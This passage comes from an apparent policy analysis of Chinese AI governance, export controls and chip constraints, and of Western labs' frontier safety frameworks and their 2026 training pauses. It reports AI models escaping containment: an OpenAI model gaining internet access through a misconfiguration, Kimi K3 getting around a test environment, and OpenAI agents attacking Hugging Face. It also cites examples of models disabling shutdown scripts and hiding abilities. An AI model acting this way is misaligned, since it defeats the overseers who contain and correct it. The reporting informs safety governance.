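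Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September he published an article in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, listing six major risks from AI. The first was its threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). According to NDTV Profit, Chen also worried about hostile forces spreading rumours with deepfakes and bots, foreign spies using AI to collect data, and leading countries monopolising technical standards. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

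The dangers Chen describes, according to these reports, come mostly from what people do with AI. His article is good evidence of what the security services fear. Those fears give a minister little reason to ask Chinese laboratories to slow down, and he would probably want better Chinese models for defence.

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post cites Matt Sheehan's opinion that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

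Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发 and whether the *Qiushi* article signals a change of policy or only the journal's own view. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could simply be a period of very rapid progress. The choice affects how closely *Qiushi* is following the Western argument about self-improvement, but the warning about human survival remains under either translation. The article does not call for slowing research, so it settles less on that question than its language suggests.

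Articles in the Party press earlier in 2026 support the more cautious reading. In June *Red Flag Manuscripts*, the sister journal of *Qiushi*, published an article in which Yang Jianlei called AI a new tool of production with no consciousness or moral responsibility. Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. In January *People's Daily* had published a dialogue with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Party editors evidently allow a range of opinion. But *Qiushi* is more important than its sister journal, and its editors would be unlikely to warn of a threat to human survival if they thought the leadership objected. The *Qiushi* article is best understood as evidence that the idea of such a threat has become respectable in the Party but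 is not yet policy.

### One word for safety and political security

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which lets Chinese officials put very different dangers in one list. TC260's framework covers models that disable their own shutdown scripts, models that produce illegal information, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. American chip restrictions therefore count in China as a risk to AI *anquan*. In his commentary, Wang Yingchun likewise put national security and social stability alongside the survival of humanity.

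Some critics conclude that Westerners hear what they want to hear in Chinese statements about AI safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, made this argument in 2025. Colville was arguing against Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who had found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among Chinese and American developers, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

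Colville's evidence is the national safety standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Colville also looked at sample questions prepared partly by an organisation with a key role in drafting the standard. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism. He then asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave only statements about the government's good work, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes and praised the government's as well.

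These examples show that the tests companies must pass before launch treat censorship as part of safety and put political security first. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because the standard covers chatbots used by the public, where one would expect the Party to worry most about politics. Colville was also writing a year before version 3.0, which gives examples of models resisting shutdown and hiding their abilities. Western safety researchers study the same behaviours, so it is hard to read those passages as disguised censorship.

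Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The critics' best argument is therefore about priorities, since a Chinese company has to pass a political test to launch a chatbot, while TC260's advice on loss of control is voluntary.

Puel (2026), introducing a French translation of Chen's article in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that the Party worries most about its own hold on politics and that Chinese leaders have said little about AI development running out of control. The first claim fits Chen's list of risks, but the second is overstated, since Xi had spoken about human control in July and TC260 had published version 3.0 a week earlier.

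The Party's concern with its own power could lead it to either slow AI research or speed it up. Its leaders do not tolerate independent newspapers, so they have an obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, and they might one day restrict research because of it. They might equally decide that the greatest danger is the United States having a more powerful AI.

### How Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

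On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to moderate the pace of frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him. According to Mint, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that Washington should keep its controls on chip exports, along with other measures to slow China.

*Global Times*, a combative state newspaper, replied the next day. It called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to limit China's development through technological barriers and monopolies over regulation. It also argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. On 14 September, *China Daily* accused three companies of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editorial compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before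 announcing the guest list, and said that a safety framework without China "is not quite global".

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The next day he gave a fuller and milder answer, which ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. He said that because AI was developing so fast, it was all the more important to adjust regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

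So Beijing rejected the American proposal while accepting part of the reason for it. The editorials objected mainly to who would make the rules and whom the rules would hold back. Any Chinese government, however worried about AI, would probably have refused a plan that slowed China through export controls. The September replies are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an equal slowdown that both countries could verify. Beijing did not propose such a slowdown itself, although Guo had the opportunity to do so when speaking to reporters over two days.

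Later statements have been no more favorable to slowing AI research. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked Americans for debating whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development" while China's advanced steadily. The writer denied that this progress was unchecked and credited it to careful policy and support for innovation.

### Talks with the United States

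The two governments have discussed AI at several meetings. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, Burns, a former American ambassador to China, recalls that on the first day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement to talk about AI. The immediate worry was that criminals or terrorists could use a model as capable as Mythos. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

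The leaders met again in September, this time in Washington. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese name would cover almost any subject in AI, from military use to trade in chips. An incident channel could help one government warn the other when a model escapes, but it would not require either to prevent the research that produced the model.

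Commentators at CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, thought the renewed dialogue could succeed if both governments moved quickly, because the two countries seemed to be starting to agree that AI safety is important. They cited laboratory leaders in both countries who were talking more openly about preparing for AGI.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to put "joint guardrails" on AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Trump did not define the guardrails in the remarks jacquesthibs quotes, so they might cover weapons, the sharing of dangerous models or nothing specific. There is no sign that either government has agreed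 to limit training.

An earlier promise gives some reason for caution. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. No formal talks followed, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, summarising a New York Times report. Actualno adds that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen but did not mention the role of AI in nuclear weapons. Beijing still raises military AI elsewhere. In September Sun Lei, its deputy permanent representative at the United Nations, urged governments to approach it cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

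### Pauses, caps and red lines

TC260 says China must hold a "safety bottom line" (安全底线), which is the closest thing to a red line in the official texts. Crossing it would mean risks to national security and human survival, but nobody has said which abilities would put a model across it. Under a usable red line, the Beijing laboratory would, for example, have to stop work if its model copied itself onto an outside server. The commentary on the *Qiushi* website comes nearest to addressing laboratories directly. Its author, Zhong Yan, wants the world's leading AI companies to pursue research "with a prudent attitude" and to give their models the necessary guardrails.

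In a commentary on the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan accepts that loss of control is a real risk, but says the answer is "by no means to refuse to develop and use AI" but to govern it faster. Zhong Yan criticises the European Union for rules so strict that they harm innovation, and blames the attack on American neglect of safety. However, Chinese models can cause the same problem. In August, researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

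Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a research institute linked to the Chinese intelligence services, wrote on 26 November that "technology runs ahead and institutions lag behind." His article appeared in the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). An American advocate of an AI slowdown might describe the problem in similar terms, but Fu's solution is to speed up the institutions. He wants officials to prepare for the worst, and he calls for faster AI legislation under stronger Party leadership and a national network that uses AI to detect threats in real time.

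A serious accident might change officials' minds. A New York Times opinion article on 23 November predicted that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and advised Americans who fear losing their lead to "just wait". The *Global Times* article was a reply to it. The delays to chatbot launches in 2023 make the prediction plausible, but they affected services offered to the public, and a more recent case suggests otherwise. When Anthropic released Mythos earlier in 2026 and showed that a model could find security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed, according to Mint, and pressed Chinese companies to match the technology.

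## What else restrains Chinese laboratories in practice?

The shortage of advanced chips restrains AGI research in China more than any Chinese regulator does. Officials have wide powers over the laboratories and use them often, sometimes without a published rule. In the publicly known cases, though, they were policing content, guarding data or keeping technology in the country. There is no public case of officials stopping a company from training a model because of what the model might be able to do.

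### What regulators have punished

The CAC's penalties have mostly concerned what people see online. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against six kinds of AI abuse, including illegal AI products, careless management of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. In Shanghai, platforms guided by the local regulator removed more than 820,000 pieces of content and closed over 1,400 accounts, according to the blog Smart AI Trends (2026). By early May 2026 the CAC had also penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI over labelling, according to the news summary *China AI* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026). ByteDance, which owns all three, also trains large models, but the penalties did not concern that work.

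Training data is the only item in the 2025 campaign that relates to model development. The CAC seems to have been concerned with how companies handle their data, and a laboratory with clean data could have trained a model of any size without attracting its attention.

In its 2025 report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI, Brian Tse's research group, described enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". Officials choose a problem, pursue it hard for a few months and then turn to another, so a company can ignore a rule for years before officials suddenly enforce it. This makes it hard to judge how much the ethics reviews that apply to research restrain laboratories. There seems to be no public record of the science ministry punishing a laboratory for its AI research, but that doesn't prove it never will.

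The case closest to research began on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic, an American competitor, published a 154-page report on what it called illicit use of its Claude models by seven Chinese companies. The report alleged that Moonshot had passed more than 23 million exchanges to Claude between May and July, and DeepSeek more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. If so, some customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting answers from Claude. Anthropic said the companies also used those answers as training data. Some of the traffic came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force, and some included footage from surveillance cameras near army facilities.

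The CAC summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). These accounts all rely on unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator reportedly feared that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws. It was not investigating the models' capabilities, but if it makes the companies stop using Claude, they will lose a source of training data and their next models may improve more slowly.

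### Powers that need no AI regulation

Beijing has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised private AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as their seniority, and that it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

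In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives and individually notified the people affected, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that written rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people who officials think endanger industrial or technological security. These restrictions may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit researchers who want international careers, but they may also keep good researchers in China, so they could either slow Chinese research or speed it up.

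Officials also review foreign deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Although Manus had already moved its business from China to Singapore, the Ministry of Commerce still reviewed the sale, the National Development and Reform Commission followed with a security review, and the government made Meta undo the deal. The authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation.

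In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began talking privately to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about restricting foreign access to their best models. No rule had been published by July, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. A laboratory in those meetings had good reason to reconsider its plans before outsiders could read any rule.

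The text came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic unit for counting the calculations in a training run;
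- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

The ministries would also ban some exports outright, including AI with a high success rate at running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Specialists in loss of control worry about the same abilities. The Ministry of Commerce said the proposal was meant to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

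This is the nearest Chinese officials have come to writing a compute threshold into a binding AI rule, but the threshold would apply to exports. Without an export licence, the Beijing laboratory could still train a model far above the threshold, use the model internally to design a successor and offer it to Chinese customers. Any effect on training would be indirect, for instance if a company earned less abroad and had less to spend on its next model.

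The draft may not restrict open weights much either. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises "automatic licensing" for open-source AI. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the main question is whether this licensing will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open models. Concordia AI is more confident, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), calls the controls "not the end of open weight". ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, even though officials defend the rule on safety grounds.

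Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries decide. The duty covers sales, licences, changes of ownership and anything else the Ministry of Commerce later specifies. On 20 November 2026, the law firm Akin described both the list of technologies and the activities that require registration as unsettled (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*).

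A power like this limits a laboratory even when officials don't use it. A founder who watched the Manus sale collapse knows what Beijing can do, even without a regulation, and will probably ask before doing anything officials might dislike. The shortage of chips adds to the pressure. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, companies short of resources have more reason to follow the government's priorities, so tighter American export controls strengthen Beijing's hold over them.

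For someone worried about AGI, however, an unwritten power offers little assurance. Without a published red line, outsiders who see no intervention can't tell whether the laboratories were careful or officials weren't monitoring them. Officials can withdraw a private instruction without announcing it, and a foreign government that agreed to slow its own laboratories in return could not check that the instruction was still in force. Beijing can use the same influence to speed research up, as it did when it pressed companies to match Anthropic's Mythos.

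Regulators may become stricter about the release of very capable models. Another Lawfare article predicts that this will happen once hackers use such models in ways that embarrass the Party. The limit would depend on what a model can do, but it would apply after training.

### The shortage of chips

Chinese laboratories train their models with much less computing power than the leading American ones. ChinaTalk reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest known Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as of 20 October 2026. That is a fifth of the proposed export threshold. Colville says that OpenAI used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be five times as much. The gap between the two countries as a whole is wider, about sixteenfold on the 80,000 Hours estimate.

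Four Chinese models, however, exceed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Laboratories short of chips often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of a very large model works on any one task. Such a model needs less computation than its size suggests, so FLOP counts may understate what it can do.

Laboratories also need chips to answer users' questions, so popular products leave fewer for research. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. RAND found in 2025 that companies in this position ration their chips and run fewer and smaller training jobs. At that time, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's hardware, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Chinese chipmakers'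 share of the domestic market for AI processors has since reached 41 percent, according to the research firm IDC.

Companies can get round the American export controls by stockpiling, smuggling and using data centres abroad, from Mexico to Malaysia, according to RAND. An opinion article in Just Security in August 2026 accused Chinese developers of still relying on smuggling and foreign data centres.

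Beijing has made the shortage worse in at least one respect. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, President Trump said that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy it because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is not a neutral source, and Arcesati had earlier described a milder policy of allowing foreign chips for advanced tasks while encouraging data centres to switch to Chinese ones. Either policy lets officials influence how much computing power a laboratory can get, and so what it can train. But they want an independent chip industry, and would presumably welcome larger training runs on Huawei's chips.

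Less computing power may also mean less safety testing. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) quotes people at an AI conference in Shanghai who argued that American restrictions leave laboratories with fewer resources for tests. They have an interest in saying so, since Chinese participants also complained about export controls and wanted companies taken off American blacklists. The Asia Society adds that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, which suggests that some would not use extra chips for voluntary tests.

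### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a rough guide to China because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. The main estimates are in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Epoch AI (2026) and a later collection of Epoch AI's findings, *Open-weight models* (2026). The UK institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3 together.

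| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, for open-weight models from any country | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Joint US and UK evaluation, reported by Lawfare | Kimi K3 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
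| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities, with GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground by mid-2026. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has grown again.

The true gap may be larger than the table shows. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that the gap was larger outside its narrow cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws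 in Google's Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These estimates also compare released models, so they do not measure the gap between the laboratories' internal models, which matters more for recursive self-improvement.

### Does trailing make precautions less necessary?

Some people in China think the lag makes the most serious dangers less urgent. According to Mint, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that American laboratories are further ahead, so their staff "may see more dangerous things" than Chinese researchers do. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a large state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control from AGI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

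This argument has some merit. If an American company has already run a more capable model for six months without disaster, a weaker Chinese model is less likely to cause an unforeseen one. The Chinese laboratory can also learn from the American company's tests and accidents if the company publishes them.

But a model with dangerous capabilities is no safer because another model had them first. A Chinese model will probably match today's American models within a year, and much sooner on most of these estimates. Zhipu, for example, claimed in August that it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", which suggests that he does not see the lag as a reason to skip precautions.

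The argument is weakest once a laboratory publishes its weights, because a less capable model without working safeguards can do more harm than a more capable one with them. An American company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that once the weights are open, others can retrain the model to get round its safeguards and the developer can't contain it. The joint evaluation found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, so in that case there were few safeguards to remove.

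UK AISI therefore sees the lag as a short period for defenders to prepare before the same cyber abilities become available without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A Chinese laboratory could also use those months to run the tests that American laboratories ran on the earlier model, and finish them before it publishes its own model.

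## What have Western frontier laboratories committed to, and what binds them?

The leading Western laboratories have written policies that cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt development of a model that becomes too dangerous, whereas no binding Chinese rule requires a halt based on a model's capabilities. But the companies can rewrite their policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its strictest promise. California and the European Union have made part of this practice law. Developers there must assess dangers, publish their plans and report accidents, but they still largely decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train.

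### How a frontier safety policy works

A company first names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the policy calls for a particular safeguard, and someone has to decide whether work can continue.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works for biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with basic technical training) make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI runs automated tests on every stage of making such a weapon, from idea to release, and may also run laboratory studies or have experts try to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must protect the model from theft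 and guard against misuse before offering it to outsiders. The group then recommends for or against the launch. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

OpenAI judges its own models, and its tests can miss abilities that a model has. It treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's ability and bases its decision on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. This is sensible because the tests are unreliable, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that OpenAI has broken its own rule.

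Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Most of the others came after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to assess severe risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Read literally, this last promise covers the training of AGI, but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework in its progress report before the Paris summit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did.

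### Which clauses cover research

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, most required safeguards apply before release, but OpenAI must also tighten security during development. A model that reaches High in hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, it is to "halt further development".

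OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement matters most for AGI. A model reaches High in this category when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the only consequence is tighter security. It reaches Critical if it becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. The company could confirm that result only after months of faster research.

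OpenAI sets no separate Critical threshold for other abilities that worry specialists in loss of control, such as resisting shutdown, self-replicating or undermining safeguards. It lists them as subjects for research.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before launching the model. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

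Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misbehaviour or automated research than earlier ones. At a minimum, that includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but it can use the model in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to continue.

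Anthropic's threshold for automated research is high. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July the company clarified that the second test would not be met if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress stayed constant, for example because other sources of progress had slowed. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. A laboratory could therefore come to depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting that test.

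### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much simpler commitment, which did not depend on what competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy, version 3.0, on 24 February. In the current policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It describes the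 goals in its own safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay development, both for "highly capable" models, which have crossed the threshold for automated research. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has not promised to wait in what people usually call a race, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless. In April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

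On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models were below an earlier threshold for automated research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A critic could say that the company loosened the rule just as it was about to matter. Anthropic attributes the change to competition, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

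GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defends Anthropic's change on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but it implies that the old promise was less reliable than it looked. Anthropic gave up the promise because competitors might not make the same one, so the earlier policy does not prove that Western laboratories are more restrained than Chinese ones.

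OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made some of their commitments conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical level without comparable protection. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. Under Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopts some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too. A Chinese company that published a very capable model with few safeguards could therefore lead an American laboratory to relax its own safety requirements.

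### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their research. There is no sign that a regulator ordered them to.

| When | Company | What it stopped or held back | Stated trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Attack by its agents on Hugging Face | Some work still on hold in mid-August |
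| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might be Critical in hacking | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Security concerns | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training got round network controls | 11 days |
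| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Not given |
| Reported in December | Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | None; unrelated to safety incidents, it says | Six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause is the best example of a safety policy affecting research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributed the company's concern to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company continued with smaller training runs to see how the models behaved and to check its safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August,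 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. That is close to the framework's text, which lets OpenAI continue once it has specified good enough safeguards. The framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. The company was still rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, its first model to be rated that high. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, according to the news agency AFP. The threshold delayed Astra by weeks and led to stronger safeguards, but it did not keep the model off the market.

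OpenAI's September pause began after a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration on the 20th and gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI post of 18 November. The post itself, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), confirms that the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A containment failure prompted this pause, so OpenAI evidently stops work for reasons other than a test result.

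Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of the month it had announced a partial pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relies partly on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. None of the situations in which its policy promises a delay clearly applied, so Anthropic seems to have done more than it had committed to.

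OpenAI reported that its pause caused significant expense and delays to its research, and said it had stopped work without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The pauses of known length lasted six weeks at most, while ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind. The companies have shown that they will pause briefly when they are months ahead, but it is unknown what they would do if a Chinese competitor were two weeks behind.

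It is also somewhat unclear who at OpenAI would notice the next warning sign. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and applies to a company as soon as the company starts training one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework has to cover internal use, including the danger that a model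 evades its developer's oversight.

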